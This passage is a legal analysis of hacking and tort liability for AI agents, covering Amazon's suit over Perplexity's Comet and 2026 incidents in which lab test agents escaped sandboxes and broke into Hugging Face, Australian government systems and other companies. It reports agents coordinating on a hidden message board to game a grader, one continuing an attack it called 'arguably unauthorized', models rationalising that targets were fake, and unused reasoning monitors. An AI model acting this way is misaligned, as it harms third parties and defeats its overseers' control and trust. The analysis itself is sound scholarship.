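Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant through password-protected accounts after Amazon had told the company to stay out. Amazon argued that the servers were therefore not passive. In April it called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law, and in an August request for a rehearing it called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. If a malicious web page can take over an agent logged in to someone's account, the account's host has good reason to keep that agent out. Under the August ruling, the host could not use the CFAA to do so, at least if the agent is built like Comet.

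EFF replied that the act requires access by the defendant, and that Amazon's disapproval does not meet that requirement. EFF also said that large companies too often use the act to bully newcomers, and that even programmers who only make tools for other people ask its lawyers about the risk. In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading, because they were concerned about journalists and researchers who use automated tools.

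These replies are persuasive about hacking law, but they don't remove the security problem. Amazon lost on security mainly because, as SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains, the judges found little proof that cybersecurity harm was likely. Amazon also complained that the Assistant might not find the best price or product, but the judges thought users would blame the Assistant for that, since they had chosen to use it.

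The disguise is harder to defend, because getting past a deliberate block looks more like hacking than ignoring a letter does. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) argues that the user's password remained valid, so Amazon had restricted her choice of software but not her access to the account. This resembles the argument that a CAPTCHA only limits how people may buy tickets. Wu's argument works for a customer who is entitled to use the account, but it would not help somebody using a stolen password.

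Wu also points out that Amazon offers its own agent, "Buy for Me", which buys goods from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers. This suggests that Amazon might not want to be subject to a rule that lets any website base a hacking claim on its objection to an agent, though it doesn't refute Amazon's reading of the statute.

### Back to the terms of use

On September 10, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the appeal, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case continues because the appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction. Smith had stressed that the ruling was limited to "access" on the facts before the court. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

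On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, saying that what the company told the judges was inconsistent with how its own servers work. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers do communicate with its own, the August ruling will lose its factual basis.

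Amazon had just started blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a popup warning that access by an unauthorized AI agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use stored passwords without seeing them. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Amazon fell back on its conditions of use because Muse gave no name that Amazon could list in robots.txt, a file where websites name unwelcome bots.

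Amazon now compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This is fairer than comparing them to intruders, because it describes a commercial relationship that one side doesn't want. But a restaurant that turns down a delivery app's orders is unlikely to accuse the courier of burglary. The analogy supports a duty to identify the agent and perhaps a contract claim, but offers little support for a hacking claim.

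Contract claims shift the risk from the toolmaker to the customer who uses the tool, a point HaystackID attributes to Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt. He thought platforms might pursue users with demand letters and lawsuits, as the recording industry once did. Amazon's terms already allow it to close the accounts of people who use forbidden agents. Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had closed any account over the Assistant, which is unsurprising because those users are its customers.

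### Where the software runs

The ruling rests on where the agent's browser runs. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in 2025, works on a virtual computer owned by OpenAI instead of in a browser on the user's machine. If the user asks it for the same kettle, OpenAI's computer requests the page from Amazon. Amazon receives much the same clicks on behalf of the same customer, but OpenAI is now communicating with Amazon directly. Smith expressly left open whether greater control over an agent could count as entry on different facts.

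It is hard to see why this detail should matter so much. Suppose a car's owner chooses the destination, and a company's software receives video from the car's camera and sends back every turn of the wheel. Most people would say the company was doing much of the driving, even though its computers never left their building. Perplexity's servers did something similar inside the user's browser.

The best answer is that liability under the CFAA depends on who enters a computer, not on who steers the browser, and that the user was entitled to enter her own account. But whether her permission was enough is a question of authorization, which Smith did not reach. *Power Ventures* favored Amazon on that question, and a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel normally cannot overrule an earlier decision of the court. That may be why the opinion relies so heavily on which computer communicates with which.

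Wu would instead ask whether the agent was acting for the user or for the company that provides it. If the agent does what the user asked, the company would presumptively share her right to enter, wherever the software runs. The company would lose that right if it used her session for its own purposes, such as collecting Amazon's prices for its own product. This test seems better because it would treat Comet and ChatGPT agent the same way when ordering the same kettle. It is harder to apply, since Amazon never sees what the user asked for. Wu replies that Amazon can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence in a lawsuit.

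Neither approach works well for an agent that chooses its own targets. The judges noted that the Assistant depended on the user's direction, and in their example she had sent it to Amazon. Suppose she instead asks an agent to find the cheapest kettle anywhere, and overnight it visits 60 websites, most of which she has never heard of. The court's reasoning would still make her the person who accessed them, because she is the only person whose computer was involved. But the CFAA also requires that the access be intentional, and it's hard to argue that hers was.

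### When the user meant no harm

Treating an agent as a tool can leave a gap in criminal liability, as in the case of the wholesaler whose agent used a leaked password to copy a competitor's price list. If the agent ran on the wholesaler's computers, by Smith's reasoning the wholesaler accessed the competitor's website. The wholesaler had no authorization, but it did not intend the break-in. The developer did not access the website, so a court could not convict it as the intruder even if the developer had known that the agent sometimes tried leaked passwords.

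Wu's test gives the same result. The agent was acting for the wholesaler and could inherit only the wholesaler's rights, which didn't include a right to enter. The access was therefore unauthorized, but the test still doesn't identify a person who intended it. If a developer deliberately built an agent to break in through unsuspecting customers, the innocent agent doctrine would treat the break-in as the developer's own act, but few developers will do that.

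Hinderaker's question about whether an AI agent has intent therefore went unanswered. EFF rightly considered it irrelevant to the case, because the users and Perplexity all wanted the Assistant to shop at Amazon. The question would matter in a prosecution of the wholesaler. The competitor could still sue for negligence, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling would not prevent that.

### Lawyers' advice to developers

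Within three days of the ruling, law firms were advising developers on how to apply it. WSGR advised AI agent operators to avoid connecting their own computers directly to the websites their agents visit. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warned that agents carry a greater risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. Ropes & Gray told developers that "architecture matters", but added that the ruling is not a safe harbor and that terms of service can still lead to contract claims.

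This is sensible legal advice. Under the ruling, a developer can reduce its CFAA risk by moving part of its software from one computer to another, without making the agent any less likely to break into something. Comet already had the architecture the ruling favors when researchers found that attackers could hijack it.

An agent that runs in the user's browser, the design the access test favors, isn't reliably safer than one that runs on the company's servers. The agent in the browser works alongside the user's email and bank accounts, while a virtual computer on the company's servers can be isolated from them. However, a company that stores many customers' passwords on its servers puts all of them at risk in a single breach. Which design is safer depends on how well the company builds it, which isn't part of the access test.

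WSGR also advised businesses to ask who ultimately controls what their tool does. Smith had left open whether more control could make a developer the one who enters, so a cautious lawyer might recommend that developers keep less control. But a developer needs some control to stop an agent that has started trying other people's passwords.

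## AI agents that broke into outside computers in 2026

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Perplexity could argue that its customers were the ones using Amazon's website, but OpenAI had no customer to whom it could attribute the intrusion. By early October, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar intrusions, and OpenAI had admitted that its agents also entered Australian government systems. Some of the largest AI developers now had the wholesaler's problem, because their software had done what hacking law prohibits and apparently no person had meant it to.

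### The test that reached Hugging Face

OpenAI uses a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can hack. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret text. The agents work in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no open connection to the internet. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that, to measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping hackers.

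Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software, and from July 8 they used that server to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

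Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack, but the company found no tampering with the models and datasets it publishes. The agents had already worked out their secret texts, but they were looking for a way to fool the scoring program because they believed it would also check how they had done it, although OpenAI's version made no such check.

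Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that it would fail if it did anything else. This is nearly the opposite of the account in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), which described the agents as following instructions to "accomplish some goal by any means necessary". One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while a few others refused to take part.

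OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack, by the company's own account:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On July 5, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the software server. They shut it down, blocked the flaws they knew of and told the server's maker about the main one. The leaders in charge did not grasp what the message board meant.
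- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until July 20. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so this chronology relies on the company's own account.

### Anthropic's simulation and Australia's Medicare portal

The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three intrusions, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth from January 2026. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other. Neither company knew that the machines were connected.

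One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September it judged the models more harshly, concluding that they had explained away good evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. This was a judgment about the models' behavior, not about anyone's legal guilt.

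Jamaica Gleaner's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration for a similar intrusion and that Google disclosed one of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorized actions online.

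On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by Services Australia, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). It did not reach anyone's medical records, Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not tell the Australian authorities until September, when it wrote to a general email address, according to Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Four days later, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed another breach.

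### Everything but the intent

The CFAA's general offense, section 1030(a)(2), requires that someone intentionally access a computer without authorization and thereby obtain information from a protected computer. The Hugging Face attack easily meets most of these requirements.

OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers even under the Ninth Circuit's narrow test in the Perplexity case, because the agents' requests started from OpenAI's own computers. The agents had no authorization on either the locked-gate or the broken-promise view, since they got in by using other people's credentials and exploiting security flaws. The servers were "protected computers" because the term covers practically any computer connected to the internet. The agents also obtained information, including credentials and private code.

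The remaining question is whether OpenAI acted "intentionally". OpenAI did intend its agents to hack the practice software in the test. Criminal law sometimes transfers an intention from one target to another, so someone who shoots at one person and kills a bystander is still a murderer. But the shooter's original aim was criminal, whereas breaking into practice software with its owner's permission is lawful, so OpenAI had no criminal intention to transfer.

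The Justice Department's charging policy also requires prosecutors to be able to show that the accused knew, at the time of the access, which facts made it unauthorized, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). On July 11, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The department can change its policy, which does not bind courts, but the statute would still require that the accused acted "intentionally". Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current law.

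Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sorts such cases by what the user asked for. Someone who tells an agent to break into a company is guilty, just as if he had used any other tool. If neither the developer nor the operator expected the break-in, intent is hard to prove. The paper also describes a case between these two, in which a user gives a capable agent a vague goal, and suggests that a court might ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to count as knowing participation. This test seems too generous to prosecutors, because people foresee many results they don't intend, and a foreseeable break-in is usually evidence of carelessness.

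A prosecution would not be much easier under Australian law, because the federal offense of unauthorized access to restricted data also requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorized.

### Reckless damage

Another part of the CFAA does use the word "recklessly". Section 1030(a)(5) covers damage to computers and contains three offenses:

| Offense | Entering the computer | Causing the damage |
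|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | No entry required, but the defendant must knowingly send a program, code or command | Must be intentional |
| (a)(5)(B) | Must be intentional and unauthorized | Must be at least reckless |
| (a)(5)(C) | Must be intentional and unauthorized | No mental state required, but there must be damage and loss |

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that (a)(5)(B) could apply to these intrusions. A company may be disregarding a known risk if it gives a highly capable model hacking tasks, deliberately disables its safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks.

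There is good evidence that OpenAI was careless. When it resumed testing on July 7, its staff knew that someone had taken control of the server between the sandboxes and the internet. They had already traced earlier suspicious activity on that server to an ExploitGym run. The company also had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

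Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial risk without a good enough reason. OpenAI had blocked the flaws it knew about, and the agents escaped through others it had not found. It also had a decent reason to switch off the filters, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. That reason does not apply to the monitors, which could have tracked the agents without limiting what they could do. A jury could reasonably find OpenAI reckless from July 7 onward. Anthropic has a better defense because it did not know its test machines were online, and failing to check looks more like negligence than recklessness.

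Even a finding of recklessness would not be enough for a conviction under (a)(5)(B), because recklessness there concerns only the damage. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intentionally entered the computer. Disabling a safeguard can show that a company cared too little about whether its agents got out, but not that it wanted them inside Hugging Face's servers.

Cohen and colleagues cite a 2021 case in which a court let a CFAA claim against Porsche proceed over a remote software update that damaged a car. Porsche did not intend the damage, but it did intend to send the update to the car. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that victims could sue under the CFAA for recklessness. A civil plaintiff also has to prove a violation of the act, so the requirement of intentional access would still apply.

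Proving damage might also be difficult. The CFAA defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, and copying a file does not obviously impair either. But Hugging Face had to rebuild the servers that the agents had taken over. One of Anthropic's models deleted a real company's records, which is a clearer example of damage.

### The worm of 1988

The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), which Cohen and colleagues also cite. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to expose weak security on the early internet, and he designed the worm to use little of each computer's processing time.

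Before copying itself, the worm checked whether the computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would keep the worm out by setting their computers to always report that they had one, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would run this check. Copies piled up, and computers at universities, military sites and research centers crashed or stopped responding. Dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site.

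The CFAA at that time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused at least $1,000 in losses by damaging information or keeping others from using the computers. Morris said he had not meant to cause any damage. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that this did not matter because "intentionally" applied only to the access. An earlier version of the act had repeated the intent requirement before the harm, but Congress removed the repetition in 1986. Morris was sentenced to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

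| | Morris's worm | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Expose weak security by spreading across a national network | Measure how well models can hack practice software |
| Outside computers | Morris meant the worm to enter them without permission | OpenAI meant the agents to stay out of them |
| Ways in | Morris wrote them into the program | The agents found them |
| The surprise | The worm made far too many copies | The agents left the sandbox and attacked another company |
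| Harm | Computers crashed or became unusable | The agents copied data and credentials, and the victim rebuilt servers |

Morris misjudged how much his program would copy itself, but he meant it to enter other people's computers. His case would resemble OpenAI's if he had tried the worm on an isolated network in a Cornell laboratory and it had escaped through a cable he didn't know about. The Second Circuit's ruling would then have helped him, because it requires the access to be intentional, and his would not have been. The judges also relied on a Senate report, according to which Congress wanted to punish intentional entry, not mistaken or careless entry.

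It matters much less that the agents found their own way in. Someone who tells an agent to get into as many companies as it can intends the break-ins, even if he doesn't know how the agent will do it. *Morris* supports this, because Morris was guilty even though he didn't direct the worm's individual steps or choose each computer it entered. The precedent is therefore useful against people who send agents out to hack, but it is of little use when an agent escapes.

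Techdirt adds that the worm did real damage while these agents did little. That difference might influence a prosecutor's decision, but it is a weaker legal argument than the lack of intent, because section 1030(a)(2) does not require damage.

### "OpenAI employee"

At a Senate hearing at the end of September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested taking any of the long reports on the Hugging Face attack and replacing the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt."

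An employee who wrote that an attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then took part in it would probably be committing a crime, and would find it hard to mount a defense in court. Comparing the agent to an employee shows that the wording of hacking law already covers this conduct, but that a company can avoid criminal liability when an AI agent does what would be a crime if its staff did it by hand.

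The obvious objection to Ohm's approach is that no employee decided to hack anything. CyberScoop reports that no human at OpenAI or the other companies directed or even suggested the hacks. Slabe (2026) also points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that respondeat superior requires an employee with a guilty mind, and the only such employee here is the one Ohm's editing creates. A court that followed Ohm would have to find a guilty mind in software, which the Ninth Circuit had just treated as a tool.

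Even if the agents had been employees, OpenAI might have had a defense. An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee committed against its orders, but usually only if the employee acted at least partly to benefit the company. Suppose 700 employees taking an internal exam broke into another firm to learn how to fool the examiner. They would all be guilty of hacking, but their employer wanted an honest exam, and it is hard to see how the break-in benefited the company.

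In Anthropic's case, substituting an imaginary human employee for the AI agent could even lead to an acquittal. The employee's boss told him that everything he could reach was part of a simulation. If he honestly believed that, he did not know the facts that made his access unauthorized. A prosecutor would reply that he had deliberately avoided learning the truth.

Anthropic's researchers studied much the same question about Mythos 5. When they reran parts of its test with altered evidence, making the outside world look more real hardly changed its behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. They also regretted how confidently they had described the model's beliefs in July, because they had relied on what it wrote. Judges and jurors would find such questions at least as difficult, and under Ohm's approach a company's guilt would depend on the answers.

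### After the first incident

A more conventional argument starts with what people at the companies knew. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that only the first company whose agents broke into outside computers could say it had not known they were capable of it. He thinks that after several incidents, it is hard to argue that the next incident is not at least "knowing".

Companies have had notice of the risk. The day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described another model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). After the first two companies' disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler considered the risk "no longer hypothetical." METR, the research group where Wijk and Cotra work, has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users'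 intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that by September, AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay in their test environments.

Kajunju's argument applies better to future intrusions than to most of the known ones. The companies disclosed the known intrusions one after another, but Anthropic's four and the Services Australia breach had already happened when OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's own warnings in May and June are better evidence against the company than anything another company published later.

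A prosecutor might try to combine those warnings. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew to decide whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. Under that approach, OpenAI's staff collectively knew by July 5 that agents had been passing notes and reaching the internet, and that someone had taken over an internal server. That knowledge is a strong basis for finding recklessness. But the staff did not know that agents would enter Hugging Face, and combining their knowledge does not establish an intention that none of them had.

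For future intrusions, the difficulty would instead be proving knowledge, which requires practical certainty. A company that has read all these reports knows only that an agent may break in somewhere. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, although many of those transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking.

Courts do not treat a company that digs a long tunnel as having knowingly killed a worker, even if it was nearly certain that one would die. By analogy, someone who runs many AI agents may not have knowingly broken into a computer, even if they were nearly certain that one of the agents eventually would. The CFAA also requires more than knowledge, since Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the part about access in 1986. Some judges might accept practical certainty as intent, but they could hardly accept awareness that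 a break-in was possible.

The case would be much stronger against a manager who learns that an agent is inside another company's computers and restarts it anyway, like a trading manager who restarts a spoofing program. The companies' reports describe no such decision. The closest example is the advice on June 27 to let the ExploitGym run continue, but OpenAI says the staff knew only about activity on its own network at the time.

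Repeated incidents matter more for offenses that require only recklessness. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked. The owner doesn't want the tiger to hurt anyone, but he knows it could. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, a prosecutor could consider a manslaughter charge without having to prove that anybody meant the agent to enter the hospital's network. It might be easier to convict a company of manslaughter than of the break-in.

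### Inquiries without charges

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, five weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization" (quoted by Cohen and colleagues). As Alston & Bird point out, the order does not expand the CFAA, so it applies only to conduct that is already illegal.

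Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. By September 27, the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation of any of the intrusions. Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau needed to go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", a description that would exclude every company discussed here. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. In early October, the lawyers CyberScoop interviewed were still debating which charges might be possible.

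Legislators and state officials moved faster. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an inquiry and sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by October 1. Hawley called both the test and the company's reported failure to respond properly "reckless" (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). Slabe reports that 15 states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and that Alabama then subpoenaed the company on August 24 under consumer-protection law. In Australia, OpenAI agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee in October (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026).

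These inquiries could produce evidence the outside investigators did not look for, such as what the on-call staff discussed on June 27 and who approved the restart on July 7. Consumer-protection law also suits the states better than hacking law, because it generally concerns how a company treats the public and what it tells them. A state would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted to enter Hugging Face.

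Hugging Face could have sued for negligence but chose to work with OpenAI on the repairs. Slabe considers that choice rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Other victims may choose to sue, and a new California law would help them somewhat, since it stops defendants from escaping civil liability just by saying that the AI acted on its own. The victims would still have to prove that the defendant was careless.

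A victim also has to know about the intrusion. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. When Anthropic published its findings in July, it had reached two of the three organizations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

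## What each analogy does to developers' safety spending

Comparing an AI agent to a tool, a tiger, a dog or an employee gives its developer different reasons to spend money on safety, because the analogy a court accepts can affect when the developer is liable. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its test runs for evidence against itself. A company that cared only about its legal costs might have left those records unread. Whether reading them would save it money depends on when the law holds developers liable.

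### Choosing how much care to take

The standard economic model of such choices comes from Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A company adds the price of taking care to the damages it expects to pay, and picks the level of care that makes the total smallest. For the developer of an AI agent, the total is:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H* × *L*

Here *x* is the developer's spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of harm after that spending, *H* is the size of the harm, and *L* is the share of the harm the developer expects to pay for. Shavell's model has no *L* because a liable company in that model pays for all the harm. AI developers may pay less, since they can share the blame with an operator or escape a lawsuit altogether.

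Suppose an agent could do $100 million of harm, and its developer has three options. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Spending on care | Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $10m | $10m |
| $2m | 5% | $5m | $7m |
| $5m | 1% | $1m | $6m |

Full care here means that the developer spends $5 million, the amount that is best for society. This leaves a 1 percent chance of harm, which is worth removing only if doing so costs less than another $1 million.

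The developer has a financial reason to choose full care only if it expects to pay for more than 75 percent of any harm. If it expects to pay for between 40 and 75 percent, spending $2 million is cheapest, and below 40 percent, spending nothing is cheapest. The Florida jury put 33 percent of the fault for the Key Largo crash on Tesla. In this example, a developer that expected to pay that share however careful it was, with no punitive damages, would spend nothing on care. In practice, a jury would probably blame a careful developer less, which gives it some further reason to spend.

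### If the agent is a tool

On the simplest version of the tool analogy, the user is liable for whatever the agent does. The developer bears none of the liability, so its three options cost it nothing, $2 million and $5 million, and it chooses to spend nothing on care.

If a court treats an agent as a tool, its developer may still have to pay for injuries under product liability, as a ladder's maker may when the ladder breaks under a careful user. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes liability rules based on how people and AI systems work together, concludes that product liability applies most cleanly when the AI is a mere tool with a defect. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's agent a tool only to decide who had accessed Amazon, so its ruling would not stop a court from treating some other agent as defective. An agent that breaks into a website nobody told it to enter seems more like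 a defective tool than a misused one.

Product liability also has gaps. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis pointed out in *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) that a bank's lending software or a hedge fund's trading program may never count as a "product", because the company built it for its own use. The same would be true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Diamantis also thought most injured bystanders could not sue under product liability. That seems too pessimistic, since both people hit in the Key Largo crash were bystanders and their design claim went to a jury.

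Users might also push developers to take care. If the wholesaler had to pay for all the harm its agent caused, it would pay $5 million more for an agent that reduced its expected bill from $10 million to $1 million. In Shavell's restaurant example, diners who know how likely each restaurant's food is to make them sick will pay more to eat at a clean one. If they know only the average risk, a clean restaurant can't charge more than a dirty one, and its owner has no financial reason to keep it clean. Buyers of AI agents probably know even less about the products than diners know about kitchens. When nobody intended the harm, the user often escapes criminal punishment too, so fear of punishment gives them no reason to demand a safer agent.

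Holding both parties liable avoids a danger noted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), that a party with nothing at stake will invest too little in safety. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses, finds that making the supplier liable gives the companies a direct reason to invest in safety but also reduces the profits that pay for it. In one version of the model, the supplier charges higher fees and safety investment stays the same. That result is less likely where the supplier's training methods largely determine the risk, because a supplier that makes its model safer can keep the savings.

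### Tigers and dynamite

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a much stricter analogy. Someone who keeps a pet tiger or blasts rock with dynamite pays for the resulting injuries even if he was careful. The law calls blasting "abnormally dangerous" because it is uncommon and creates large risks however carefully people do it. Weil argues that courts should treat developing the most advanced AI systems the same way. The developer would then expect to pay for all the harm. Its options would cost it $10 million, $7 million and $6 million, the same as they cost society, so it would choose full care, the cheapest.

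Weil thinks that ordinary negligence law would achieve less, because courts ask narrow questions. After a car accident they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but never whether he needed such a large car. A developer that does the testing and fine-tuning customary in the industry would therefore seldom be liable. Suppose that taking no care costs a developer $10 million because it must pay for the harm, while customary care costs $2 million and greater care costs $5 million. The developer would then take only customary care.

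Courts can require more care than is customary in an industry. Mukherjee and Chang recall a ruling that tugboat operators had a duty to listen for storm warnings once radios were available, regardless of custom. If a court required the $5 million precautions, full care would be the developer's cheapest option under negligence law too. But the court would have to know that such precautions existed and were worth the money. The developer usually knows more about this than a judge, and strict liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge even if no one explains the technology in court.

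Strict liability also affects how much people use agents. In Shavell's example, a taxi driver who is always careful is never liable for negligence, so his fares leave out the cost of the accidents that still happen. As a result, people take too many rides. Similarly, a careful developer could leave the remaining $1 million of expected harm out of the agent's price, and customers would use the agent for tasks that are not worth the risk. Under strict liability, the price would include that harm.

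The tiger analogy fits some AI systems better than others. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law excerpted in course materials from Lewis & Clark Law School, defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. That definition fairly describes a model told to practice hacking with its safety filters off, but it hardly fits an agent that orders kettles. The Restatement's rule on wild animals also covers only "physical harm", so even a court that accepted the analogy might not apply the rule to an agent that copied a price list.

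### A dog's first bite

Developers would presumably rather compare their agents to dogs, which people have bred to be useful and mostly harmless. Under the Restatement, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knows, or has reason to know, that the dog is unusually dangerous. This is called the "one free bite" rule because owners often learn that a dog is dangerous from its first bite.

Testing is how an AI developer finds out, and it leaves records that a victim's lawyer can obtain. Suppose the care in the example consists largely of testing. Without any, the victim can prove that the developer knew of the danger in only 10 percent of cases. The more it tests, the easier the proof becomes:

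| Spending on care | Chance of proving knowledge | Expected damages | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $1m | $1m |
| $2m | 80% | $4m | $6m |
| $5m | 100% | $1m | $6m |

The developer saves $5 million by staying ignorant, while the victims bear $9 million of the $10 million in expected harm. Testing makes the agent safer in this example, but it also removes the developer's best defense.

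The words "reason to know" reduce this problem only a little. They cover an owner who has seen his dog snap at children but hasn't concluded that it is dangerous, but they don't clearly require him to find out how it behaves. Developers would profit less from ignorance if courts held that they *should* have tested, and so should have known. In the example, testing becomes cheaper than not testing once victims can win more than 60 percent of their cases against developers that didn't test.

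According to LawShelf, a legal education site, several states have passed statutes that abolish the free bite and make owners liable even if the dog had never been dangerous before. Those states treat dog owners like tiger owners, who are liable even if they didn't know their animal was dangerous.

### The employee whom nobody audits

In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis proposes that a company should be liable for an algorithm's conduct as it would be for an employee's if the company substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. He worried that companies were already automating work to reduce their liability. His rule would remove the legal advantage of replacing an employee with software.

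The control requirement gives a company a reason to give up control, as some makers of smart contracts did. Slabe also objects that respondeat superior ignores how good a company's safeguards were. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis himself set out criteria for any rule that holds one party liable for another's algorithm, and found that most existing models failed them.

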